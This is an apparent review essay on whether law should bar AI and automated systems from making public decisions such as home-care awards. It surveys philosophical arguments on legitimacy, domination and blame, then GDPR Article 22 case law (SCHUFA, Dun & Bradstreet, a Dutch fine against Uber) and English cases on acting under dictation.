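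That reply does not rule out a bar on automated decisions. An individual right only helps people who know about it and have the energy to use it, whereas a bar binds the agency whether or not anyone complains. Huq accepts that wider effects might justify keeping human decisions in particular places. A legislature could agree with everything he says about rights and still bar automated decisions where it wanted the law to keep developing.

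Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. He uses "calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who call a forecast calibrated if the things it rates at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. He leaves to later work most of what due process, privacy and equality would require.

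Such a right would protect claimants from a bad system but not from a good system's mistakes. Huq says we should ask whether the system was flawed, not whether it erred in one person's case, and points out that criminal courts also tolerate some wrongful convictions. On that view, the 100 people the system gets wrong in the example above may have no complaint, although people convicted in criminal courts can appeal.

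### From a better decision to a duty to automate

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses Huq's argument. He thinks people deserve the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. He expects that calls for a right to human decisions may eventually give way, at least in some areas, to calls for a right to machine decisions.

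One of Coglianese's examples is eBay, which offers buyers and sellers a fully automated way to settle disputes. Customers who have used it are more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute. This shows that people can accept a machine's ruling, but eBay's customers can shop elsewhere. A home-care claimant usually has only one agency, so she will come back however badly it treats her. Coglianese is more persuasive about delay. Some claimants now wait years for a human decision, and a slightly better answer helps them little if it comes that late.

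Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further. She argues for a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people, and thinks the law should sometimes forbid human intervention altogether. She complains of a double standard, because lawmakers examine the failures of AI in isolation and demand a human more insistently as the stakes rise. She would compare machine and human on six points:

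- performance against the desired outcomes
- the number of people they can reach
- how well anyone can understand the decision
- how easily anyone can trace a failure
- prospects for improvement
- arrangements for liability

Aviation is Lobel's strongest example. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on, so the rules require automated control where an error would be most dangerous. She also supports the California governor's veto of a 2023 bill that would have required human safety drivers in self-driving trucks, partly because a human override could make the trucks less safe. The fourth row of the table shows how that can happen.

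But everyone agrees on what a good result is when two aircraft pass each other. Lobel's first comparison takes the "desired outcomes" as given, and none of the other five addresses who chose them. Some of her evidence also supports a weaker claim than the one she makes. The child welfare study she cites found that algorithmic tools helped caseworkers and made invasive investigations less likely, which supports using AI for advice. Even the medical studies in which AI outperforms doctors mostly test diagnosis, which has a factual answer.

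### What a score leaves out

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi call the step from "people decide badly" to "machines should decide" the Awful Human Argument. They object that turning a decision over to a machine changes what the decision is about, so the machine isn't making the same decision better.

Their main worry is that developers need data a program can process, so what is easy to count can crowd out what is harder to count. In university admissions, the most consistent method is to use only grades and test scores, but a university may also want an applicant with an unusual history or a class with varied interests. In home care, a form is more likely to record that a claimant needs help with meals than that she stops eating when she has to eat alone.

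Part of this objection is out of date, because a language model can read a care worker's notes or a letter from the claimant's daughter, so developers no longer have to reduce everything to numbers first. The objection still applies to deciding how much each fact should count. Solove and Matsumi use sentencing as an example. A tool may predict whether someone will reoffend, but the prediction doesn't settle how much that risk should affect the sentence. They doubt that "accurate" has a clear meaning in sentencing, because the right sentence depends on what punishment is for.

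The same problem arises if an agency has ten spare hours of care and two claimants. Claimant A is worse off, but claimant B would benefit more from the hours. Suppose the agency scores both of them from 0 to 10 on need and on benefit, and combines the scores like this:

priority = w × need + (1 − w) × benefit

Suppose applicant A scores 9 for need and 4 for benefit, and applicant B scores 5 and 7. If need and benefit have equal weight, A wins by 6.5 to 6. If need has a weight of 0.4 and benefit 0.6, B wins by 6.2 to 6. Whoever sets the weights has therefore chosen between them, perhaps years before either applied. More data won't reveal the correct weights, because old awards show only how past officials weighed need against benefit.

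Huq accepts a version of this. He thinks machine decisions are inappropriate where there is too little data, no sensible quantity to predict, or an ethical component. In 2020 he saw no prospect of machines making ethical decisions well. Language models now answer moral questions fluently, so ability is no longer the main issue. Someone still needs the standing to choose w, and a model that ranks A above B has in effect used a w that nobody chose or can look up.

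Huq's exception is also wider than it looks. He lists welfare decisions among those that machines could plausibly take over, but applying a regulation that provides "hours sufficient to meet the claimant's needs" requires a value judgement about what counts as sufficient.

Officials also use weights, which may be private and may vary between officials. Solove and Matsumi see some merit in this variation, since an inconsistent bias does less harm than one that a machine applies to everybody. That is true across the population, but it doesn't help the claimant who gets the biased official. If a legislature debates and publishes w, claimants can at least see it and campaign against it. So the objection supports requiring people to choose the weights openly more than it supports barring a program that only applies them.

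The program still could not detect that a new kind of case calls for different weights. An official might, but Solove and Matsumi are doubtful about combining officials with programs. They cite an experiment in which warnings about a sentencing tool's limits had no significant effect on people's decisions.

### Choices with no best answer

Choosing w is hard because need and benefit have no common scale. Kozlovski (2023) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to argue, in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, that some choices have no right answer for a machine to find.

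Suppose someone must choose between working as an accountant, which offers more financial security, and as a musician, which offers more artistic pleasure. After careful thought, neither job seems better. They aren't equally good either, because then any small improvement to one would make it the better choice, and paying the accountant another $500 a year might not. Chang calls such options "on a par". Kozlovski says that the person then has to commit to being someone who puts security or art first, and that this commitment creates a reason that wasn't there before. Someone who lets an algorithm choose gives up the power to create that reason.

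A sceptic could reply that one job is better but the person can't tell which. In that case, a well-informed system might help. The $500 example doesn't rule this out, because a person who is very unsure which job is better would also stay unsure after a small rise in pay.

If Kozlovski is right, we can't tell from the stakes alone which decisions to keep from machines. People already let software trade stocks and drive cars, where mistakes are serious, because those tasks have measurable goals. Asking whether a choice is personal isn't enough either, because a health service also faces a hard choice when it must decide between the worst-off patients and those who would benefit most. A ban on automating all "high-stakes" decisions would therefore cover some that have clear answers and miss some lower-stakes ones that don't.

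The argument is easiest to accept when the person choosing bears the consequences. It is less clear why an official should be allowed to express a commitment by deciding a stranger's care. When a whole society must choose between need and benefit, its legislature can make the commitment, and software can then apply it.

Some individual awards involve hard choices. For the same money, an agency might offer 28 hours with one regular carer or 31 hours with whoever is free that day. An extra half hour wouldn't settle the choice, and neither the system nor the official has to live with the result, so the agency could ask the claimant which she would prefer.

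## Whether people have a claim to be governed by people

If the home-care system improves until officials who override it only add errors, the agency can no longer cite accuracy as a reason to leave the decision with a person. A legislature that still wanted to bar software from deciding would have to argue that letting it decide can wrong people even when it decides well. Such arguments start from the more general question of what makes it acceptable for anyone to have power over anyone else.

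### What, how and who

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) describes power as the ability to shape another party's prospects, options and attitudes when that party can't do the same in return. The agency has this power over the claimant because its award determines when she can get out of bed, and nothing she decides has a comparable effect on its staff.

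Lazar thinks such power needs justifying even if its holder uses it well. It exposes the claimant to wrongful interference, ranks her below the people who decide, and leaves some members of a community governing the rest. A good enough result can outweigh these objections, but only if no less objectionable method would do about as well. It is better to remove the objections, and for that the power has to pass three tests:

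- **What is it for?** The ends must be justified, such as meeting claimants' needs.
- **How does its holder use it?** The holder must stay within set limits and follow rules that people can know in advance. Those affected must be able to challenge decisions, and the public must be able to replace whoever breaks the rules.
- **Who holds it?** The holder must have a right to it. For the power to govern, Lazar assumes that this right comes from democratic authorisation.

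A system's accuracy matters mostly for the first test. Lazar points out that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator "just because he's a dictator".

An agency that a legislature set up to award care may still fail the third test when it automates those awards. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, accept that people with legitimate power don't need fresh permission whenever they buy software. But they think a new power relation does need it, and that automation often creates one by bringing in outside experts who make policy choices. For example, a vendor's engineer who sets the weights for need and benefit has no authorisation to choose between claimants. The public's apparent contentment doesn't help, because it may rest on ignorance, as Enron's good reputation did.

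### What the public must be able to check

Lazar's main argument concerns explanation. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The stranger is a constable but can't prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to tell who has it.

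The same applies to the rules that limit power, since nobody can enforce a limit without knowing whether officials have crossed it. Those who govern must therefore be able to explain how they reach decisions and who gave them the right to make them.

Most scholars who defend a right to explanation think the person affected should receive it. Lazar thinks agencies owe explanations mainly to the political community. If an agency without authority awards a claimant the right number of hours, she may have no complaint, but her fellow citizens do, because they have a right to decide who exercises power over them. An agency can therefore explain the system as a whole, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow, instead of writing a detailed explanation for every claimant.

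Such an explanation doesn't have to describe a model's inner workings. For home care, it would cover the rule behind the figure, the records the developers used, and whether claimants of different races with the same needs get the same hours. It would also cover who chose the weights and whether a trivial change in the file can move the figure from 28 to 20. Lazar gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically sent out thousands of notices of supposed benefit debts. An explanation of its decisions showed that it was averaging people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied.

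One objection is that most patients would choose a drug that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that trials can test the drug, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors want their patients to recover. Home care offers less of each of these safeguards. A trial could count falls and hospital admissions, but it couldn't establish how many hours are "sufficient". The agency also saves money on every hour of care it refuses.

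Others object that people can't explain themselves either, because the reasons they give are often invented afterwards. Lazar replies that an institution can describe its procedure, its evidence and its chain of authority without knowing what anyone was thinking. That is a good answer, but it supports automation as much as it supports officials, since an agency can describe the same things for a program. Lazar accepts this, and argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) that people can exercise algorithmic power properly and that societies shouldn't simply eliminate it.

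His argument therefore supports conditions on automated decisions. It supports barring them only where nobody can meet those conditions, for example if an agency lets a language model set hours and can't explain how the model weighs need against benefit.

Slater (2025) takes a stricter view in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagining an AI called Landru that designs better laws than politicians do. Politicians begin to copy its proposals, and voters eventually agree in a referendum to defer to it automatically. Slater compares the voters to an employer who tells an assistant to make all the important decisions. The assistant does not wrong the employer, but the employer loses something by no longer making those decisions. Slater would let an AI draft policy as long as the community understands each decision and can authorise it, perhaps by a vote.

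Slater's condition rules out software that makes policy itself, one care award at a time, but not software that applies a table of hours the legislature has passed, since nobody votes on individual awards now.

### Depending on someone's goodwill

The philosopher Philip Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but the slave is still unfree, because this depends on the master staying kind. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) breaks Pettit's account into three conditions. The dominator must be an agent, be able to interfere intentionally with another person's choices, and have arbitrary power, meaning roughly that nobody controls how the dominator uses it.

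Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", under which free people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. A claimant fails the test if she tidies the house before the assessor's visit and laughs at the assessor's jokes because she thinks her hours depend on it.

Pettit accepts official discretion if people can contest the decision and have good grounds to trust the official, if citizens have equal influence over the law, and if the law rests on reasons that everyone can accept. A claimant who gets 28 hours under those conditions has had "tough luck", but nobody has dominated her.

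According to Wilson's (2024) review of Niko Kolodny's 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny thinks that people have claims against being subordinate to others in power, authority or regard. He doubts that domination explains the problem, because enough people acting together can always interfere with us and no constitution can prevent that, whereas a society can do more about subordination.

On Kolodny's account, unequal power is less objectionable if the inequality is occasional, if people can escape it, or if the two sides are equals in some other recognised relationship. An assessor and a claimant may meet only once a year and have one vote each, but the claimant can't take her claim to another agency. Officials should also have no more discretion than the purpose of their office requires, and the people under their power should have an equal opportunity to influence it.

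### The case for losing the official

Sparks and Jayaram think these theories count against a bar, though they may seem to favour one. On both theories, the objection is to relations between people, and a program isn't a person. It has no will to impose, and claimants don't have to manage its moods or flatter it.

Sparks and Jayaram add that discretion remains a problem even under Pettit's conditions. The law may let police search anyone under "reasonable suspicion", and citizens may have had an equal say in that law. But the standard is vague and courts often defer to the officer, so whether a search happens still depends largely on what the officer wants. Pettit could answer that somebody has to apply the law, but Sparks and Jayaram reply that software can now do it.

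Sparks and Jayaram also find support in Kolodny, who sees an advantage in laws inherited from past generations because the dead can't be anyone's social superiors. He says the same of automated systems. If he is right, a claimant has more reason to fear the official than the software. An appeal to a human would bring back some of the discretion that automation removed, and Sparks and Jayaram suggest this may be a reason to automate appeals too.

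This goes further than Kolodny's theory. He asks for the least discretion that serves the purpose of the office, which may be quite a lot. If the purpose is to meet needs, and a nurse must have some freedom to respond when she notices that a claimant stops eating when alone, his condition allows her that freedom. Sparks and Jayaram also describe automation as a more complete form of the rule of law. Papadaki (2025), in *Can AI Empower the Rule of Law*, points out that legality in a democracy involves substantive justice as well as procedure. A program that applied an unjust table of hours with perfect consistency would achieve only the procedural part.

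### Whose will the software carries

Sparks and Jayaram give two answers to the most serious objection to their argument, which is that software carries out the will of whoever designs or orders it.

One argument is that a general rule is better than a ruler who decides case by case, even if the rule reflects the ruler's own wishes. The republican philosopher Frank Lovett notes that people under public rules know where they stand, can make plans, and don't have to "curry favor" with the powerful.

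This works for a program that adds up hours from a published table, but less well for a score that a vendor recalculates every few months, because the claimant can't know the rule in advance. Suppose a manager changes one setting and 5,000 people each lose an hour of care. The manager didn't single anyone out, which is a real improvement on a spiteful official. But the 5,000 still depend on a stranger's decision that nobody checked.

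Automation can also let one person influence far more decisions. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The head of the company that makes it could influence bail decisions across dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to change the measure of fairness it uses. Before such tools existed, nobody could do this without going through legislatures or courts.

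They also answer that software need not carry its designers' will if elected representatives adopt it, citizens can contest its decisions, and those decisions depend only on factors that everyone can accept. They concede that a bank's loan algorithm would fail these tests because it serves the bank.

These are close to the conditions under which Pettit already accepts human discretion. Sparks and Jayaram say that the conditions aren't enough to stop a police officer from dominating people, so they need a reason why the same conditions are enough for a designer. The best reason available is that a designer makes a general choice without knowing whom it will affect. This is fairly persuasive for a table of hours, but less so for a language model instructed in writing to be sceptical of claimants who live with relatives, since whoever wrote the instruction had particular people in mind.

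The premise that a machine has no will needs testing too. Lazar thinks a self-learning system need not be conscious to exercise power itself. It very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, it could have done otherwise, and nobody else effectively controls it. A language model whose operators can't trace why it made an award comes close to meeting these conditions.

In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for very advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, a case they call remote from their concerns. AI agents that plan and pursue goals have made that case less remote, although it is still unclear whether any of them has a will in the sense that matters to Pettit.

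Some republicans also deny that domination requires a will. Dorothea Gädeke describes a mugger in a sexist society who could overpower a man as easily as a woman, but would face effective punishment only for attacking a man. Gädeke concludes that only the women are dominated, because the society gives them a lower standing. On her view, a scoring rule could dominate disabled people whatever its designers wanted, and replacing it with officials who followed the same rule would not end the domination.

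So the concern about domination justifies controls on who may change the rules and a ban on systems that someone can alter without public oversight, but not a general bar on automated decisions.

### Rule by the wise

Epistocracy is rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025), Donahue considers a version in which an AI makes better decisions than any human or group of humans. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to this version.

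The demographic objection to rule by experts does not apply when the expert is an AI. The objection is that knowledgeable voters tend to be better off, so giving them more power may help people who are already advantaged. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* argues that this is a weak objection even to human experts. An AI belongs to no social class and has no neighbours to favour. It could still learn a bias from old records, but a better system could correct that.

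*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes instrumental objections to rule by experts, which are based on predicted bad results such as greater inequality, from objections that imposing values on people or dominating them is wrong whatever the results. Objections based on results get weaker as AI systems improve, so a permanent bar on AI authority would need an objection of the second kind.

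In his Collective Moral Achievement Objection, Donahue argues that every form of epistocracy denies a people as a whole an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. For example, a country might argue for decades about disabled people's needs and finally vote to fund their care. If an AI had imposed the same policy, claimants would get the same hours of care, perhaps sooner, but the country couldn't take pride in the policy as its own achievement.

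This objection would apply even to an AI that was never wrong. But under it, the claimant might have to spend those decades in bed so that her fellow citizens can achieve something. It also has little bearing on individual awards. A country achieves something by deciding to fund care and how to share it out, and it doesn't achieve more each time an official signs an award. Voters who pay for a reliable system and insist on fair weights have arguably achieved something as well. The objection is a stronger reason to bar AI from legislating than from applying the law.

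### Someone to blame

Sparks and Jayaram argue for automation but admit that it makes them somewhat uneasy. They expect that anyone who imagines a machine sentencing them to prison will feel the same, even if the sentence is perfectly just. They try to trace this unease to the idea that the people on each side of a decision should be able to change places.

Aristotle described democracy as ruling and being ruled in turn. Legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend a weaker requirement, that judge and judged *could* have changed places, which lets both see the judgment as coming from a community of equals. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that mere possibility is enough. A society could choose its rulers for life by drawing lots among children. Anyone might have been chosen, but few would call the result democratic.

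This argument fits home care better than criminal sentencing. Few judges will ever stand trial, but many officials who decide on home care will one day need help with washing and dressing, which a program never will. An official who thinks about needing that help may take more care, but one who has four minutes for each file probably won't think about it.

Sparks and Jayaram prefer a different kind of reversal, in which the claimant also judges the official who judges her. She can blame or resent an official who treats her badly, and the official will feel it. This gives her some influence and makes the two more equal. She can complain about software but can't sensibly resent it. She could blame the designer, but designers are further away and can often say, sometimes truthfully, that they didn't foresee her case. Even so, because society "isn't like a marriage," Sparks and Jayaram aren't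 sure that democracy needs more than the ability to complain.

This argument supports a bar on AI systems making decisions more directly than the others do. An agency can publish its weights and open its records, but it can't make a program answerable in the way a person is. The argument also sets a standard that many human decisions fail. An official who signs a figure that the system has already locked hasn't decided anything, even though the claimant can direct all their anger at the official.

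Blame also works better for some people than for others. If officials respond to it, a claimant whose daughter is a lawyer may well get more hours than one who is shy or too ill to argue. A claimant's hours would then depend on how an official feels about her, which the eyeball test was meant to rule out. A legislature could limit this by having software calculate the hours and requiring a named person to meet the claimant, hear her objections and record reasons for any change to the award.

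The case for a human decision-maker is strongest when the decision blames someone, for instance by finding that a claimant lied about her condition. A person accused of dishonesty has reason to want an accuser who can be ashamed of being wrong. Even Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, treats blame differently from prediction.

### When advice is too good to refuse

Some of these arguments also apply to advice. *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts* discusses the worry that politicians who defer to moral experts give those experts more influence than other citizens have. One reply is that the decisions remain legitimate as long as the advice isn't binding. That seems right when politicians feel free to ignore the advice.

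People may not feel free to reject advice from a system reputed to be cleverer than any human. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks who would be qualified to resist a judgement that people consider superintelligent, and warns of blind deference even where such a system only influences decisions. It accepts AI summaries of public opinion as tools that help people understand themselves, but objects to making them binding. Donahue's objection could also extend to advice, since a parliament that passes whatever an AI proposes achieves little itself.

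Domination can work through advice too. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz worries that personal AI advisers could manipulate their users where power is unequal. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that advisers built to his design should rule out interference by third parties. If Lang is right, people can keep the advice and prevent domination by controlling who can influence the adviser. In a benefits office, that would mean checking whether the vendor or the finance department has built a savings target into the recommended figure.

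Lazar's duty to explain also covers systems that only support important decisions, so an agency can't avoid it by calling a system's output a recommendation. The argument from blame doesn't apply to advice as long as the official is really free to refuse it, because the claimant can still blame an official who accepts a bad recommendation.

### Whom a bar could wrong

Barring AI from authority would also harm people if it led to worse decisions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that it would be hard to justify not using AI that distributes benefits and burdens better than human institutions do, as long as everyone affected has good reason to accept its outputs.

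In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, a bar that left every claim to the official alone would give 180 people a wrong answer where the system would have been right, and 80 people a right answer where the system would have been wrong. Some of the 180 would go without care that the law entitles them to, and greater self-government for their fellow citizens is a weak justification to offer them.

But officials can still get advice from a system that is barred from deciding. Claimants are then better off than under full automation if officials override the advice well, and worse off if they override it at random. So whether a bar wrongs claimants depends heavily on how officials use the advice and whether the agency gives them time to use it.

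A legislature might instead let each claimant choose between a person and the system. This would largely answer the argument from blame, because that argument concerns the claimant's own standing, which she can give up if she prefers a faster or more accurate answer. It wouldn't answer Lazar's argument, because if unauthorised power wrongs the whole community, one claimant can't consent to it on everyone else's behalf.

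Some philosophers think that AI systems have, or could come to have, interests that matter morally, so barring them from authority might be compared to old laws that kept women or religious minorities out of public office. Kolodny counts the opportunity to hold an office among the things that people can have a claim to. Those laws excluded citizens for reasons unrelated to the work, and marked them as inferior. A bar on AI systems does neither if it rests on the need for someone the public can question, blame and remove.

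A system could also have interests without having an interest in setting care hours. If it can suffer, it has a claim against cruel treatment, and a legislature can respect that claim without giving the system power over anyone. On Lazar's view, the answer is similar for humans and machines, because nobody has a right to govern others who have not authorised it.

The comparison with excluded citizens is more plausible if the system has a will of its own and wants the job. But Sparks and Jayaram's argument for automation would then no longer apply, because the claimant would again depend on the will of whoever decides her hours.

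## How the law tells a decision from a recommendation

A law against automated decisions only works if a court can tell which decisions are automated. A lawyer for a home-care claimant in the EU would start with European data protection law, which has a detailed test for this, and then turn to public law, which governs how officials use their powers. The main public-law cases here come from England and Australia. No single claimant could rely on all of them, but they show that courts can disagree about whether anyone has made a decision at all.

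### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies only if an organisation has taken a decision about a person, the decision rests "solely" on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The home-care award clearly has such effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect, and the claimant who asked for 40 hours and got 28 was refused part of a benefit. The dispute will be about the word "solely".

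Read literally, "solely" would let an agency escape Article 22 by having someone click a button. EU data protection regulators rejected that reading in guidelines they adopted in 2017, which require meaningful human involvement and "not a token review". An official who signs every figure after ten seconds therefore doesn't take the awards outside Article 22. (Regulators have since written more about what a good review involves.)

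There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A home-care agency will usually need legal authorisation, because it has no contract with the claimant and her consent means little if no other agency will pay for her care.

The authorising law must contain safeguards. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), these include sound statistical methods, measures to minimise errors, and a right to human intervention. The claimant must also be able to give her point of view and challenge the award. An automated decision that uses health data, which fills most of a care file, also requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

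The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although its text describes a right. The prohibition applies even if nobody complains, but a parliament can lift it by passing a suitable statute.

### When a score is already a decision

The hardest cases involve two organisations, one that calculates a figure and another that acts on it. The leading ruling is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved.

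A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a private German company, had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only informed its customers, and that they made the actual decisions. After the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, she went to court. The court asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision.

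Any company that sells recommendations could argue, as SCHUFA did, that only its customer makes the decision. The CJEU feared that accepting this defence would leave a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no decision to explain to OQ. The lender might owe her an explanation but generally couldn't give it, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

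The CJEU found that all three conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced that probability automatically. The score affected OQ significantly because, as the German court had found, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is an automated decision if another body "draws strongly" on the score.

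The CJEU looked for human involvement in how SCHUFA produced the score, not in how carefully anyone at the bank had considered the refusal. A conscientious loan officer may therefore make no legal difference if the bank almost always turns down people with low scores.

Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a credit score is a decision, and points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders use scores. The CJEU also set no threshold, and a commentary on Mondaq observes that the practical meaning of "draws strongly" remains open. It is enough if lenders follow the score in "almost all cases", but it is not known whether 70 per cent of cases would be enough.

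The finding about banks also concerned only low scores. Suppose a care agency's officials accept 49 of 50 recommendations to cut a claimant's hours, but only 20 of 50 recommendations to increase them. A claimant facing a cut is in much the same position as OQ, even though the overall acceptance rate of 69 per cent suggests independent judgement.

*SCHUFA* closely matches a case where an outside company calculates the 28 hours and the agency nearly always awards what the company recommends. The match is weaker if the agency runs the software itself, because the same body then holds the information and makes the award, so the gap that worried the CJEU doesn't arise. An agency could argue that the ruling covers only cases with three parties, but that argument seems weak. The CJEU also relied on the broad meaning of "decision", and the claimant loses the same hours whoever runs the software.

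This matters most when an agency's officials review each file properly but still nearly always agree with the system. Under the regulators' guidelines, a person has made the decision because the review is more than a token one. But the agency may also be drawing strongly on the system's figure, in which case the figure counts as a decision too.

### The right to an explanation

A claimant who shows that the system made a decision gains a possible veto and a right to know how the system made it. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes this right to know in detail.

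A mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had reached the opposite result. Dun & Bradstreet refused to tell her more, citing trade secrets.

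The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a care agency might tell the claimant that she would have got 33 hours if the assessor had recorded that she can't get out of bed unaided. She could then check the form and find the mistake.

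A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

Lazar thinks that agencies owe explanations mainly to the political community. The CJEU is more concerned with the individual, who can't effectively contest a system's refusal without knowing the reason for it. Agencies that use language models may also struggle to meet the "actually applied" requirement. A model can readily write a plausible explanation of why it chose 28, but the agency would have to know that the explanation describes how the model reached that figure.

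These rights apply to automated decisions. An agency that adds a proper human review may therefore avoid both the prohibition and this duty to explain the system, even if the official still gives the system's figure a lot of weight. The claimant would then have to rely on whatever duty to give reasons her national law imposes on officials.

### The drivers Uber deactivated

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about its drivers and not telling them enough about these. Toby Sterling of Reuters reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that it was the second-largest fine issued under the GDPR. The case began when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

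According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, the authority counted two kinds of deactivation as automated decisions. Uber had temporarily suspended drivers when its systems flagged possible fraud, such as a detour that seemed meant to inflate the fare. It had also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, some temporarily and some permanently. The authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions. They were also significant, because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money from them.

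So an effect doesn't have to be permanent to count. If a care agency automatically cut a claimant's hours for three weeks while it looked into her file, it would be very unlikely to succeed in arguing that the cut was too brief to matter.

Uber says that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. The authority objected partly to the timing of the reviews. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions "first", according to PPC Land (2026). A driver who wins a dispute two weeks later has still lost two weeks' income. The same reasoning applies to an agency whose system awards 28 hours unless an official objects. If nobody opens the file before the deadline, no person has taken part in that award, even though somebody could have.

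Uber also disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The second claim is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, which reports that Uber said it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number may be relevant to the size of the fine, but Article 22 protects each driver individually.

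Uber has appealed. The finding about temporary deactivations may survive even if Uber wins on the permanent ones, because its reported defense of the temporary ones is mostly that they were short. According to PPC Land, the analysis would have been different under a rewrite of Article 22 that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

### Acting under dictation

Unlike Uber, a public agency gets its powers from statutes, which usually give them to a particular office-holder. Under the traditional rule in English and Australian law, that person must exercise a discretion personally unless the statute allows delegation or lets somebody else give binding directions. Otherwise, an official who simply does what someone else dictates acts unlawfully, even if that person is a superior or a minister.

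The standard English example is *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). The housing minister had dismissed a company's appeal for permission to dig gravel on good farmland, under a policy of refusing such permission whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge accepted that courts should not interfere with a minister's planning policies, but held that the housing minister could not let a policy determine how he used his discretion and had to decide for himself.

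A manager who tells officials to enter whatever figure the system shows has adopted a similar policy, with the software in the agriculture minister's place. The award is unlawful because the official failed to use a discretion that the law gave them. The claimant therefore doesn't have to prove that software can give orders, and a court can decide the case without answering Himma's question about alarm clocks.

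A later case shows how an agency might defend itself against a claim of unlawful delegation. Ealing council had scored enough points to be rated "good", but England's Audit Commission rated it "weak" because another inspectorate had given its social services no stars. Ealing won in the High Court but lost on appeal a few weeks later (Cirell and Bennett, 2005, *Curtain falls on Ealing review*). In *Audit Commission for England and Wales v Ealing London Borough Council* (2005), the Court of Appeal found no unlawful delegation because the other inspectorate was a statutory body with its own duty to assess social services.

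An agency could cite this case to argue that it may treat someone else's assessment as decisive. The comparison is imperfect, because Parliament had given the inspectorate that job but has not appointed a software company to assess claimants. A statute that named the system would make the agency's argument much stronger.

The rule against dictation also protects claimants only where the official has discretion. If a regulation sets the hours in a table, an official who copies the total from a screen doesn't break the rule.

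In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence.

### The duty to inquire

An official may think independently and still know too little about the system to rely on it. English law has a duty to inquire, named after the *Tameside* case of 1976, which Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, wants courts to apply to AI recommendations. (He is not the Aziz Huq who argued against a right to a human decision.)

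The newly elected council in Tameside decided to keep its grammar schools instead of carrying out a plan to replace them. It had little time to select pupils for the new school year, and teachers were threatening not to help. The education minister thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to go back to the plan.

Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not informed himself properly, because he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

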